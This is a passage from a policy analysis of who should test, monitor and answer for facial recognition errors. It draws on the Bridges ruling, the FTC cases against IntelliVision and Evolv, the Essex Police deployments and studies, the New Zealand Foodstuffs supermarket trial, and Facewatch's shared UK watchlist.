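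NIST measures false matches by group for companies that reveal nothing about their training, so Jain seems to have gone too far in considering the make-up of the training data the minimum needed to confirm bias. On that view, nobody could check NEC's software while the company kept that information secret. Running the software on known faces shows whether there is a problem, while a list of training images can only suggest where one might lie. The judges would have accepted "independent verification", which is broad enough to include such a test. A developer could therefore protect its secrets and still let a police force comply, provided it allowed the test and the tester had the version the force actually uses.

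The scheme was a trial, but that did not help the force. The judges said it was, if anything, "all the more important" to gather information before or during a trial.

The court issued a declaration but did not ban the technology or set an error rate or sample size. It said it hoped other forces would do everything reasonable to make sure their software had no racial or gender bias. The force did not appeal. The equality duty under section 149 applies to public authorities, not to a supermarket that uses the same software.

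### What a shop has to write down

Australia has reached a less demanding answer for shops through privacy law. In 2024 its Privacy Commissioner found that the hardware chain Bunnings had broken the law by using facial recognition on customers. On 4 February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal overturned part of that decision. According to the commissioner's office, the OAIC, the tribunal accepted that Bunnings could scan shoppers' faces without consent for the limited purpose of fighting retail crime and protecting people in its stores from violence and abuse.

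But the tribunal agreed that Bunnings had not given customers proper notice and should have completed a "formal, structured and documented" assessment of the risks, including those to privacy. It also approved the commissioner's questions for deciding whether a shop may use a system without customers' consent, which are whether the system is a suitable and effective response to repeat offenders, whether there are less intrusive alternatives, and whether its use is proportionate.

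A retailer could complete a risk assessment without testing the system, relying instead on the vendor's brochure, since the OAIC's account mentions no requirement to measure accuracy. Still, it is hard to see how a retailer could honestly describe a system as effective without knowing how often it identifies offenders and how often it flags someone else. A written assessment at least gives a regulator something to check. Rite Aid's internal presentation would not have been an adequate assessment, because it listed no risk to shoppers.

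### Must the buyer check where the data came from?

Software can be accurate even if it was built with photographs that its developer had no right to collect. Clearview AI, an American company, built a face search engine from billions of images copied from websites. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national police force, paid to use it. In February 2021, Canadian privacy regulators found that Clearview had collected the images unlawfully.

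That June the federal Privacy Commissioner, Daniel Therrien, found that the RCMP had broken the law as well. In his view, a federal body may not collect personal information from a supplier that gathered it unlawfully, so the police should have checked before they used the service. The RCMP argued that the Privacy Act did not expressly require it to confirm the legal basis of a private partner's data, and that such a duty would be unreasonable, but it agreed to follow his recommendations. Therrien asked Parliament to write the duty into the Act, which suggests that he also saw some doubt about whether the Act already imposed it.

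The RCMP's objection has some force when a developer has trained a model on many collections of images and the buyer sees only the finished product. It is weaker for Clearview, because the photographs were the product. A police force can ask where they came from without a laboratory or volunteers, and its lawyers can judge the answer.

### When the developer vouches for itself

A buyer that runs no tests depends on what the developer says about the system. The FTC has brought two cases over such statements, and the companies settled both without admitting or denying the allegations.

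IntelliVision, a Californian developer, sold facial recognition software to companies that built it into products such as home security panels that recognise residents. From 2018 its website claimed that the software had "zero gender or racial bias" and had been trained on millions of faces. The FTC's *Complaint* alleges that the company had no tests to show that the software was unbiased or among the most accurate on the market, as it claimed. It had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people and used technology to create variants of the same faces.

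IntelliVision had submitted its algorithms to NIST, which published the results. They showed that error rates differed by sex and region of birth. In December 2023 the algorithms were not among NIST's 100 best for avoiding missed matches. A customer could have checked the advertisement against NIST's website in an afternoon, at no cost. The results also gave the FTC evidence it would not have had if IntelliVision had stayed out of the evaluation.

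The FTC finalized its IntelliVision order in January 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims*, 2025). The company may not make claims about accuracy or lack of bias unless it has "competent and reliable testing" to support them. Qualified people must carry out the tests objectively, using methods that experts generally accept. The company must also record the date, method and results of the tests, the number and source of the images and people used, any demographic information collected, and anything that contradicts the findings.

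This order gives buyers limited help. IntelliVision has to test only if it wants to make claims, and the order does not require it to show customers the records. A developer that promises nothing, like Rite Aid's first vendor, could comply with the same terms without running any tests.

Evolv sells walk-through weapons scanners, which use electromagnetic fields and AI to tell a gun or knife from a laptop. As with facial recognition, the user has to choose between misses and false alarms. Schools make up half of Evolv's business, and more than 800 had its scanners. According to the FTC, Evolv falsely advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which somebody then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%.

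Evolv advertised a test report from a sports security centre at the University of Southern Mississippi as the work of a "fully independent third party". According to Ferguson's (2024) summary of the FTC's allegations in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Evolv had helped design the experiment and worked with the centre to remove negative findings from the report. NBC Chicago found that Evolv released a 25-page version and withheld a 52-page one. The longer version came out in 2022 only because somebody mistakenly released it to the technology publication IPVM after a public records request.

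A school that asked its vendor for test results, as Rite Aid failed to do, could have received the 25 pages and felt reassured. It would also have needed to ask who designed and paid for the test, and whether there was a fuller report.

The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts. The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) excludes any school or district that had run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners more than 45 days after first using them. The order does not explain these exclusions. The most likely explanation is that these customers had a chance to watch the scanners work before they committed more money, or were large enough to protect their own interests. If so, the FTC expected more checking from buyers who were better able to do it, but still held the developer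 responsible for misleading the others.

Evolv disputes that account. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*, the company says the FTC challenged its past marketing, not the core efficacy of its products, and that it has consistently encouraged customers to test independently. That is sound advice for a large school district, but it is less convincing from a company that allegedly shaped the independent test it advertised.

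### What if the buyer is small?

All this may seem too much to ask of a corner shop, which has no statistician or pool of volunteers, and whose vendor has little reason to answer its questions. A testing duty that ignores this could result in a lot of copied paperwork, or in only national chains using facial recognition. The Court of Appeal's standard of reasonable steps allows for differences in resources, but it does not specify what a shopkeeper should do.

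Buyers can share much of the testing. One laboratory test of a given version applies to every shop or police force that uses that version, and a trade association or franchisor could pay for the test. Foodstuffs North Island, for example, used an outside evaluator on behalf of its stores. With a shared test, each shop would need to check only what is specific to its site.

A shop can do part of that check cheaply, because ordinary customers supply the data. It could run the system for a few weeks without sending alerts to staff on the floor, and have somebody compare each pair of faces afterwards. If there are no false alerts in *n* passes, the shop can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. (This follows from setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05.) To show that the system beats Corsight's rate of one in 5,700, the shop would need about 17,000 passes with no false alerts.

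Such a trial would not show how many listed people the system misses, since nobody knows how many came in, and it would run into Edgell's problem if the shop wanted to compare racial groups. The shop needs volunteers or a laboratory to answer those questions. It would also be scanning real customers, and in Australia it would have to tell them, because the Bunnings tribunal confirmed that even momentary collection of personal information counts as collection.

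A legislature could also make developers disclose what they know. Most of the information in the IntelliVision records would fit in a short document that the developer could send to every customer. It would need to state the version and threshold tested and the error rates for each group. This would cost a developer far less than it would cost thousands of shops to find out for themselves, and it would not have to reveal any training data. But disclosure works best alongside independent testing because, as Evolv's case shows, a developer that has to publish a report still has an incentive to arrange a flattering one.

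The remaining option is not to buy the system. For a public body in England, *Bridges* comes close to requiring this when a vendor will neither share its results nor permit an outside test, because the body then has no way to meet its duty. A large developer loses little when one police force refuses to buy, but if every force has the same duty, the developer must share its results, permit a test or lose them all as customers. Shops have no such common duty, so if a careful shopkeeper refuses, a competitor may buy the system anyway.

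Retailers may object that refusing the software also carries risks. A shop without facial recognition relies on guards' memories, and guards also accuse the wrong people, at a rate nobody has tested. That is a fair reason not to demand perfection from the software, but it doesn't justify installing it without finding out how it compares with guards, especially since a camera checks everyone who comes in, while a guard looks closely at only a few.

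A small shop often buys a service rather than software, which makes the problem easier. Facewatch controls most of its system, so it could test an installation far more easily than the shopkeeper could and compare the results with those from other sites. If the deployer always had to run the on-site test, the job would in such cases fall to the party that controls the least of the system.

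## Who should monitor a system once it is running?

A test done before launch goes out of date. Someone adds names to the watchlist, moves a camera or installs a new version of the software, and the error rates change.

The deployer's staff learn how each alert turned out, and the deployer usually receives the complaint if they got it wrong. The developer can spot faults that many customers share, and it controls the updates. Each therefore needs the other to pass on what it knows. How much a developer sees without asking depends on who runs the system. Facewatch's own server handles every alert. Essex Police, a force east of London, runs a closed system and wipes it after each use, under a procedure it updated in April (Essex Police, 2026). Its suppliers therefore depend largely on what officers tell them.

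### Four false positives in Essex

Essex Police began using live facial recognition in August 2024. The Israeli company Corsight makes the algorithm, and Digital Barriers supplies the software around it. Officers park a marked van in a busy street and compare passers-by with a watchlist of about 2,000 people, some wanted and some missing. Jennings (2026), the detective superintendent who authorises the deployments, reports in *Equality impact assessment* that the system scanned about 2.6 million faces in its first 76 deployments and produced 350 alerts that the force counts as positive and four false positives.

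The first false positive came in Southend on 19 October 2024, when an officer approached the wrong person. The force found that somebody had uploaded a thumbnail instead of the original photograph, and Corsight reconfigured the software to reject poor images. Staff also replayed the day's CCTV at a threshold of 40 instead of 55 and found four more people who appeared to be on the watchlist but had not triggered an alert. They would not have appeared in an alert log. The force deletes this footage within 31 days, so such a review has to start quickly.

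The repair failed. On 18 August 2025 the system accepted a 1.9-kilobyte image, which it should have refused, and matched it to the wrong person. Five days later another false match scored 55.19, barely over the threshold. On 26 August the system matched a passer-by to a side view of a missing child, scoring 75.46. The force stopped using the system that day. Corsight then set a minimum width of 100 pixels for faces on the watchlist and raised the minimum for passers-by from 50 pixels to 60.

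On its public web page, Essex Police attributes all four errors to poor-quality images. This doesn't fit well with Jennings's description of the second August image as of reasonable quality and the third as more than twice the recommended file size. A side view is a poor image in the sense that it is hard to match, but a filter for small faces would let it through. The score of 75.46 is also far above 61, the level from which the National Physical Laboratory recorded no false alerts. If Corsight had only the web page to go on, it would fix the upload filter without investigating why a stranger scored 75.

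### The Cambridge study

Essex Police had a second reason to stop using the cameras. In February 2025, University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past police vans in Chelmsford while the cameras were in use. At Essex's threshold of 55, the system recognised 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. It very rarely misidentified anyone, but it recognised men more often than women. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that it also recognised Black participants more often than the rest, by a statistically significant margin. Jennings puts the gap between Black and white participants at about ten people in every hundred.

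This is a disparity even though the matches are correct. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people, all wanted for the same offence, walk past the van. The system will pick out about ten more of the Black suspects than the white ones. Police have good grounds to stop each of them, but the white suspects are more likely to get away, and nobody chose to enforce the law that way. For missing people the disadvantage is reversed, because the van is less likely to find a white teenager than a Black one.

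Wilding and Booth report that four of the six people the system misidentified were Black, although only a quarter of the participants were. If each of the six had a one in four chance of being Black, four or more would be Black about 4% of the time. The researchers also thought chance alone was an unlikely explanation. Jennings nevertheless summarises the study as finding no disparity in incorrect identifications at a threshold of 55. Some of the six errors may have occurred at lower thresholds, and six is a very small number.

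Essex Police says in *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) that it checked its past deployments and found no disparity "following an alert, intervention, or arrest". Like Edgell's review in South Wales, that check started with people who had triggered an alert, so it could not show whom the system had missed. The force also does not routinely record the demographic make-up of its watchlists, reasoning that it chooses entries from crime data and intelligence. However, in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), calls for forces to test routinely for bias, including bias from the composition of the watchlist.

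### A second evaluation with a different answer

About three months after the Cambridge report, Essex received the National Physical Laboratory's evaluation of the same product. The laboratory also found that the software recognised Black men most often (94%) and white men least often (86%). But it concluded that differences this large between the six groups could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.15).

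The two studies differ less than this suggests. By the National Physical Laboratory's published figures, the gap between Black and white men is about three times its standard error, which would count as significant if the laboratory had planned to compare only those two groups. It instead tested all six together, which guards against picking out the most extreme pair afterwards. It also noted that attendance could explain part of the gap without bias, since more Black participants came on the day with the best recognition rate. Still, a non-significant result does not establish that the groups fare equally.

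The studies disagree much more about how many people the system recognises. The laboratory put the figure at 89%, while the Cambridge researchers found 50.7% in Chelmsford. The laboratory replayed footage filmed in London and Cardiff on bright days in 2022 and compared it with custody-style portraits taken the same day. Participants were told not to look down at their phones while walking towards the camera. The Cambridge researchers used Essex's own vans on Essex streets. These different conditions probably account for some of the gap, and if so, Corsight cannot close it alone, because the force is responsible for the cameras and watchlist pictures. The Data Ethics Committee (2025), an independent panel that advises public services in Essex, told the force not to ignore either study and suggested bringing the two teams together to work out why their results differed.

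The Cambridge researchers suggested lowering the threshold. In the laboratory's data, lowering it from 55 to 45 narrows the recognition gap between Black and white men from eight points to five, but makes false alerts more unequal. At 45, with a watchlist of 180,000, the system raised a false alert on 5% of passes by Black women and on none by white women. With a list as short as Essex's, the laboratory would expect about a hundredth of that rate. Paul Taylor, the police chief scientific adviser, recommended that the force not go above 55, or below 50 except in exceptional need. Essex stayed at 55. This is defensible, since a false alert can lead officers to stop an innocent person, but the disparity that the Cambridge team found remains unless the software has improved.

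Corsight told the force that it had reduced the disparity and was working on further improvements. A police spokesperson told Computer Weekly, in *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*, that the force worked with the supplier to update the software and "then sought further academic assessment". Yet Jennings dates the laboratory's testing to May 2025, before the pause. If those dates are right, neither study measured the updated software. Essex cites only the supplier's confirmation as evidence that the update helped.

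Computer Weekly reported in May 2025 that NIST held no information to support the accuracy figures Corsight cited. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026) accused the force of taking the company's claims at face value and using a system it "had not even tested". The second charge is overstated, because the force spent two days in July 2024 testing the system on its own officers and saw no false positives at a threshold of 45. But a two-day trial on officers was unlikely to find a ten-point gap between ethnic groups.

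### The audit and the return to the streets

The ICO audited the force in November 2025, with its consent, and published the result on 17 March 2026, according to the ICO's *Essex Police* (2026). The auditors found a "reasonable" level of assurance that the force's live facial recognition complied with data protection law. They examined governance and did not test the software. Their report, published nearly seven months after the last deployment, also disclosed that the force had stopped using the vans. The force has since given two reasons for the pause. Jennings links it to the August false positives, and later statements link it to the Cambridge study.

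Deployments resumed in April 2026. By late July, Essex had scanned another 353,000 faces in 22 deployments, with 173 alerts, 57 arrests and no false positives, according to a company announcement that Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* summarises. This is a good result but weak evidence that the update worked. At the earlier rate of four false positives in 2.6 million faces, there was already about a 58% chance of seeing none in a run of this length. The announcement also does not indicate how many people on the watchlist walked past unrecognised, the subject of the Cambridge team's main finding.

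Essex Police list no incorrect alerts but one incorrect intervention for one recent deployment, and do not explain the entry. Officers may have approached the wrong person after a correct alert, as staff did at Sainsbury's. A count of false positives would leave out that kind of mistake.

### Who may set the threshold, and who must know?

Essex had to make one decision about one van, whereas the threshold for the police national database affects about 25,000 searches a month by forces across the country. Police chiefs changed that threshold twice within weeks in 2024.

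The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the database's algorithm, version 5.5 of a Cognitec product, for the Home Office. When the right person was in the database, the software found them in over 99% of searches at the setting police used. Quinn, writing for the news site Digit, gives its false positive rates as 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. The differences by sex, skin colour and age were statistically significant at a threshold of 0.8, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council have refused to disclose the current threshold, so outsiders cannot tell which of the laboratory's results apply to police searches now.

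The council reversed its higher threshold after police forces complained. The forces had a valid point, since they run the investigations and a laboratory cannot judge how useful a lead is. The Home Office says a trained operator and then an investigator check every possible match. But Pete Fussey, who once independently reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights".

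The dispute was about how many searches returned a possible match, when it should have been about how many of those matches led to the right person. At 25,000 searches a month, the fall from 56% to 14% meant about 10,500 fewer searches with a possible match to follow up. Forces could have traced a few hundred of these to see how many had led to the right person. If almost none had, the higher threshold would have saved detectives' time as well as sparing innocent people. Only the forces could have checked this, because neither Cognitec nor the laboratory knows how an investigation ends.

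It is reasonable for a senior officer to set the threshold, because the choice involves weighing missed offenders against wrongful suspicion, and a software company should not make it for the public. But police notice a lost lead at once, while most of the harm from a false positive falls on other people. Essex Police's procedure partly addresses this problem. The authorising officer normally sets the threshold at or above the level where tests detect no bias, and must give a full written rationale for going lower. Officers must also consult a chief officer, who can veto the deployment. A threshold that applies to every force in the country needs at least as much explanation.

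Someone outside the organisations running the system also needs to see the monitoring results. Police chiefs learned of the bias in their facial recognition technology in September 2024 and ministers in October, according to Parallel Parliament. The ICO, the data protection regulator, heard about it in late November 2025, about a week before the Home Office published the results. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called this disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and the police. For more than a year, the regulator could not question a decision to return to a setting that police chiefs knew to be more biased. Two of the elected police and crime commissioners who oversee forces wrote in a statement for their association, the APCC, that police had used the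 technology "without adequate safeguards in place".

By November 2025, police forces had told the council of no wrongful arrests resulting from these searches. That is only partly reassuring, because nobody knows how many people officers questioned after a wrong match. The government has asked the police inspectorate to find out whether the bias affected anyone, which good records would have made much easier.

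### A minimal routine

A fairly simple routine would have exposed most of the problems in these two cases sooner. Some steps require both the developer and the business deploying the system.

| Step | What the deployer can do | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Log each alert and its outcome | Have staff record what they did and whether the match was right, wrong or unconfirmed | Build the log into the product |
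| Compute error rates by site and group | Count false alerts; use volunteers to measure misses | Combine counts from all customers |
| Apply a stopping rule | Switch the system off | Warn every customer or withdraw a faulty version |
| Report faults | Send the score, settings and image details | Find the cause, fix it and tell other customers |
| Retest after an update | Repeat the on-site check and review the threshold | Test the new version and let a laboratory test it |

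Essex already does much of the first step, which Rite Aid mostly skipped. An operator logs every alert, the officer who approaches someone reports back, and a commander evaluates each deployment. The log needs a category for matches that nobody confirmed. Officers intervened after 143 of the 173 alerts since April, so in the other 30 cases, any judgment that the match was correct presumably rests on comparing two pictures. Record-keeping is a wider problem. The ICO audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, which the forces accepted fully or in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* lists clear records among the areas needing urgent attention.

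An error rate depends on what the errors are divided by. Essex's four false positives amount to one in about 650,000 faces scanned and one in about 90 alerts. A passer-by can use the first rate to see how small her risk is, while an officer needs the second to judge how far to trust an alert. In one place, the force's web page gives 108,000 faces for the same 76 deployments, which would make the rate per face one in 27,000. Four false positives are too few to compare error rates by sex, let alone by sex and ethnicity together, so someone has to combine the counts of many deployers. The developer is well placed to do this, but because it also sells the product, a regulator or national body would be a better choice for police forces.

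Essex's stated limit, which national police guidance also suggests, is one false alert per 1,000 faces. This is almost useless as a stopping rule, because an average Essex deployment scans 34,000 faces and the limit would allow 34 false alerts in a day. The force actually had far fewer, with one in the previous year and then three in nine days, after which it stopped. A rule to pause after the second false alert in any month would have halted the vans on 23 August, and officers would not have stopped somebody three days later because of a missing child's photograph. The rule should also cover misses and state in advance what evidence permits a restart. Otherwise the force may restart because of pressure to resume, much as complaints about lost leads ended the higher threshold on the national database within a month.

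A deployer can report a fault without sending images of anyone's face to a company. Jennings's notes on the August errors consist mostly of file sizes, scores and a description of each picture, which is enough to start an investigation. Digital Barriers is the intermediary between the force and Corsight, so the contracts should specify who passes a report on and how quickly. Corsight then has to warn its other customers, since Essex may not know who they are. When a repair arrives, the deployer should test it with inputs likely to make it fail. Uploading a few deliberately bad thumbnails every month would have taken minutes and might have exposed the failed filter before 18 August.

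Retesting can cost little if the test material is reused. The National Physical Laboratory evaluated Corsight's software with the footage and volunteers' portraits it had used for NEC's, so it could run an updated version on the same material without hiring anyone. A quick rerun on stored footage would be enough for a small patch, where developers may object that a full evaluation would delay repairs, including urgent ones. A new algorithm would need a full test. After either kind of update, the deployer has to reconsider its threshold, because a score of 55 may not mean the same thing in the new version. Essex once promised that a setting of "0.6 or above" would treat groups equally, but Biometric Update traced that number to the laboratory's test of NEC's software, a different product.

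Deployers can also fail to update. When the laboratory tested version 5.5 for the Home Office, Cognitec had reached version 5.9. Elke Oberg, the company's marketing manager, said in Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* that the later versions were more accurate and had much less bias. If she is right, an update that fixed at least some of the problem was available while police chiefs argued about the threshold. A developer should have to tell customers which errors each new version reduces, and a deployer should have to install each new version or record why it has not.

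## Who should handle false matches and answer to the people accused?

A shop that monitors its system will sometimes find that its staff have stopped the wrong person. Someone then has to explain the mistake to that person, correct any false record and make amends.

Supermarkets in New Zealand provide an unusually detailed count of false matches. In 2024, Foodstuffs North Island tested facial recognition in 25 stores. Privacy Commissioner Michael Webster had recommended a trial, and in June 2025 his inquiry found that the trial had complied with the Privacy Act. Warner reported in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that the finding was "not a green light" for other retailers.

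### 226 million scans and nine wrong approaches

Between 8 February and 7 September 2024, the cameras scanned 225,972,004 faces. The software raised 1,742 alerts, of which 1,208 were confirmed matches, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner. Scarlatti, an analytics firm that evaluated the trial for Foodstuffs, found nine cases in which staff approached the wrong person. Staff asked two of these people to leave. Scarlatti attributed all nine cases to failures in the human process, according to Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* (2024).

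There was one alert for about every 130,000 scans, which makes the system sound superb. But staff did not confirm 534 of the alerts, or 31%, which makes it sound poor. Both figures can hold because very few of the people who walked in were on a watchlist. Suppose, for simplicity, that every unconfirmed alert was false and every confirmed one was true. With *F* false alerts and *T* true ones, the share of alerts that are false is

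*F* / (*F* + *T*) = 534 / (534 + 1,208) ≈ 31%.

On that assumption, the software raised a false alert once in about 423,000 scans and a true one once in about 187,000, because listed people so rarely came in. If they had visited ten times as often, the same software would have raised about 12,080 true alerts and still about 534 false ones, so only 4% of its alerts would have been false. If they had visited a tenth as often, 82% would have been false. The share of false alerts depends on how often listed people visit as well as on the software.

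The total works out at about 42,000 scans per store per day, many more than an ordinary supermarket has customers, so the cameras must have scanned most people several times per visit. A shopper's chance of setting off an alert on one visit was correspondingly higher than one in 130,000.

The nine wrong approaches and 534 unconfirmed alerts don't establish that staff caught nearly all the false alerts, because the published figures don't show which kind of alert led to each approach. If two employees wrongly agreed that the faces matched, the alert would count as confirmed. If staff approached somebody before checking, or corrected the log afterwards, the alert could be among the 534. Staff may also have approached the wrong person after a correct alert, as they did at Sainsbury's.

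The number of approaches is a better basis for comparison. About half the alerts led to one, so staff approached roughly 870 people and misidentified about one in 97. O'Shea (2024), in *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial*, made the same calculation for the watchdog Consumer NZ and got one in 175, because only five misidentifications were known at that point. Foodstuffs North Island had announced only one of the five. It listed the other four separately, as customers whose identity staff had worked out only by talking to them, but O'Shea pointed out that these were mistakes too.

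Foodstuffs later said that it had "gotten it right over 98% of the time". That roughly fits the cases where staff approached someone, but staff confirmed only 69% of the software's alerts. The 98% therefore describes the software and its human checkers together, and a shop that skipped the checks could not expect the same result.

Even the figure of nine is uncertain because the notes were poor. *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, Sagen's guest post for the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties, cites the full inquiry report for a count of 117 alerts where checking failed or may have failed. In up to 13 of them, staff approached someone without the required check or discovered later that they had the wrong person. In another 31, they approached someone but didn't record whether the match was right. In the remaining 73, it is unclear whether they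 approached anyone.

A missing note isn't evidence of a wrong approach, so Sagen goes too far in arguing that the true number of failures was much higher than 13. If all 117 approaches with missing notes had been wrong, the error rate would have been about 13% instead of 1%. Better notes would have settled the question, but the real rate was probably near 1%, since a wrongly accused customer is likely to protest and staff are likely to remember it.

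### Can two employees catch the software's mistakes?

Foodstuffs had designed its safeguards with feedback from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner. Two trained employees had to verify each match before anyone acted on it. Stores could list only people whose behavior had been seriously harmful, particularly violent, and could not list children or people they thought vulnerable. They did not share their lists. During the trial Foodstuffs also raised the match threshold from 90% to 92.5%, partly to reduce what the office calls the "computer says yes" risk, that employees will accept a match because a machine produced it.

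A second checker helps most when the two people judge separately. If each wrongly accepts one false match in ten, and their mistakes are independent, together they accept only one in 100. If the second employee merely follows the first, the pair do little better than one person. In Warren Rajah's case at Sainsbury's, colleagues acted on one employee's nod. A shop can avoid this at no cost by having the second employee decide before hearing what the first one thinks. (The EU's AI Act contains a two-person check as well.)

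Both checkers also depend on the same watchlist photograph. Sagen cites the inquiry's finding that Foodstuffs should have looked for low-quality images before the trial began, and that its failure to do so contributed to a serious misidentification. "Human error" is therefore a less reassuring explanation than it sounds, because it includes the mistakes of whoever uploaded a bad picture and whoever let the trial start without checking the images, as well as those of the employee in the aisle.

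Webster's office could not be confident that the software's developers had dealt with possible bias affecting Māori and Pacific people, because they had not trained it on New Zealand's population. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025), a summary of the findings, therefore calls for human checks to reduce the remaining risk. According to Biometric Update, Foodstuffs told reporters that the developer's data included Polynesian and Indigenous Australian faces, but their inclusion does not establish the error rates for New Zealand shoppers.

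Human checks reduce wrong approaches but do not necessarily make them fairer. Suppose the software raised three times as many false alerts per visit for Māori shoppers as for others, and staff wrongly accepted one in 50 of those alerts in both groups. Wrong approaches would be rare, but Māori shoppers would still face three times the risk. The trial could not show whether anything like this happened, because Foodstuffs collected no ethnicity data, citing privacy. Nine cases would have been too few to compare groups anyway. Webster has since told the company to monitor how skin tone affects accuracy and staff responses.

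In one well-known case among the nine, staff at a New World supermarket in Rotorua banned a Māori woman even though she showed them identification, according to O'Shea. RNZ's *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025) reports that she took her case to the Human Rights Review Tribunal in December 2024, claiming that the technology was discriminatory. Foodstuffs records a listed person's name only if it has one, and when a photograph has no name attached, a driving licence cannot prove that its holder is someone else. Staff therefore need to know in advance what evidence will end a confrontation.

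Scarlatti's director, Adam Barker, argued that the benefits outweighed such risks. His firm estimated that the system had averted about 100 serious incidents, or 11 for every wrong approach. Critics doubted the estimate. O'Shea noted that an earlier figure of 130 equalled all the assaults and abuse Foodstuffs had reported from its 320 stores in an earlier six months. Sagen added that the comparison stores had stopped reporting regularly, which weakened the trial. She also cited the evaluator's view that facial recognition most likely increased the chance of a false approach, because staff approached more people overall.

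Even if Barker is right, the system mostly benefited staff and other shoppers, while nine people were falsely accused. This is a good reason for a shop that keeps the system to compensate those nine.

### How Foodstuffs handles complaints

Foodstuffs North Island now requires two employees to approve each new watchlist entry and each match. Entries for accomplices expire after three months, and those for offenders expire after two years at most. A shopper can ask a store whether she is on its list and have errors corrected. If staff misidentify someone, they follow a set process, and the person may choose to resolve the matter through Māori custom.

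These rules could frustrate an innocent shopper. To have her entry removed, she must email the store's name, the date and time of the incident, what happened and why the store should delete her data. If staff have confused her with a shoplifter, she may not know when the theft took place and would have to make an access request first.

The other problem comes from a privacy safeguard that deletes the picture behind each alert at midnight. Head office keeps a record of the alert for three years, but without the picture. If a shopper complains the next morning, nobody can repeat the comparison that led staff to her, unless the store's separate CCTV shows her clearly. Foodstuffs could keep the daily deletion for ordinary alerts but save the picture whenever staff approach the wrong person or a customer objects.

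Wrongly banned shoppers may also find it harder to shop elsewhere. Woolworths, the other big supermarket group, has begun trialling facial recognition in two Auckland stores after what it says was a 360% rise in weapons incidents over four years (News Wire, *Woolworths trials facial recognition in Auckland supermarkets*, 2026).

### One watchlist for many British shops

A false entry at a Foodstuffs store can cause trouble only in that store. Facewatch's customers in Britain share what the data protection regulator, the ICO (2023), called a "national facial recognition watchlist", so one company's shop can receive an alert about someone another company reported. The customers include Sainsbury's, B&M and Spar, according to *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged* (Stan, 2026). According to a 2022 legal complaint summarised by SmarterArticles, Facewatch circulated entries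 within about 8 miles in London and 46 miles in very rural areas. Those distances come from the company's opponents and may have changed since.

Facewatch presents itself as the data controller for the whole network and says this shields retailers from the regulatory burden, but under its own terms the shops are controllers too. A retailer that reads only the sales pitch could easily think it has handed over more responsibility than it has.

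In an earlier examination of Facewatch, the ICO told the company in February 2022 that its use of personal data failed to balance its own and its customers' interests against people's rights. The ICO listed breaches of the rules on fairness and transparency, how long companies may keep data, biometric and criminal-offence data, and children's rights, among others. It accepted that preventing crime was a legitimate purpose.

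Facewatch sent more information and made or promised changes. On 28 March 2023 the ICO closed the case without regulatory action, but warned that it would look again if it heard of further incidents. The changes are blacked out in the published letter, so shoppers cannot check whether any of them made a false entry easier to correct. Big Brother Watch (2023), a campaign group that complained in July 2022, says the findings vindicated it, although the ICO had reached them five months before the complaint.

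Facewatch then announced that the ICO had found it "fully compliant", and it put the regulator's logo on its banners. The ICO replied publicly that it had given no blanket approval, and asked the company to correct its statement and remove the logo.

### Whose mistake was it?

B&M barred Byron Long over a theft that never happened. He obtained the CCTV footage himself, and it showed him paying for his cat treats. B&M apologised, confirmed that his data was no longer on Facewatch and offered a £25 voucher, which he refused as an insult. Facewatch's Michele Bond replied that users "must confirm the accuracy of the information provided" and that the company had suspended the user responsible. *Information Commissioner probes facial recognition case where shopper was wrongly accused* (Shipton, 2026) reports that by February 2026, more than nine months after Long's removal from the shop, the ICO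 was seeking information from both companies.

Bond's reply is partly fair, because a B&M user made the accusation, but Facewatch says it reviews every entry first. A reviewer cannot tell from a witness statement and a still picture whether a man paid. The full video and the till record would show that, and Facewatch could ask for both before circulating an accusation to other shops. When it suspends a user for a false entry, it should also check that user's other entries.

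According to SmarterArticles, Facewatch advertises 99.98% accuracy, a figure based on matches it judges itself. Long's face presumably matched the photograph on the list, so the alert that got him thrown out would count as accurate.

In February 2026, staff at a Home Bargains in Chester told Ian Clayton, a retired health and safety professional, to put down his shopping and leave. He had trouble finding anyone to ask about it. SmarterArticles reports that when he rang the number on the Facewatch poster, a recording told him to send an email. He learned that the system had wrongly linked him to a shoplifting incident only after making a subject access request, a formal demand for one's own data. Rajah had to send Facewatch his passport and a photograph of himself to find out that he was not on the list. The staff who removed him had the other man's picture on a phone.

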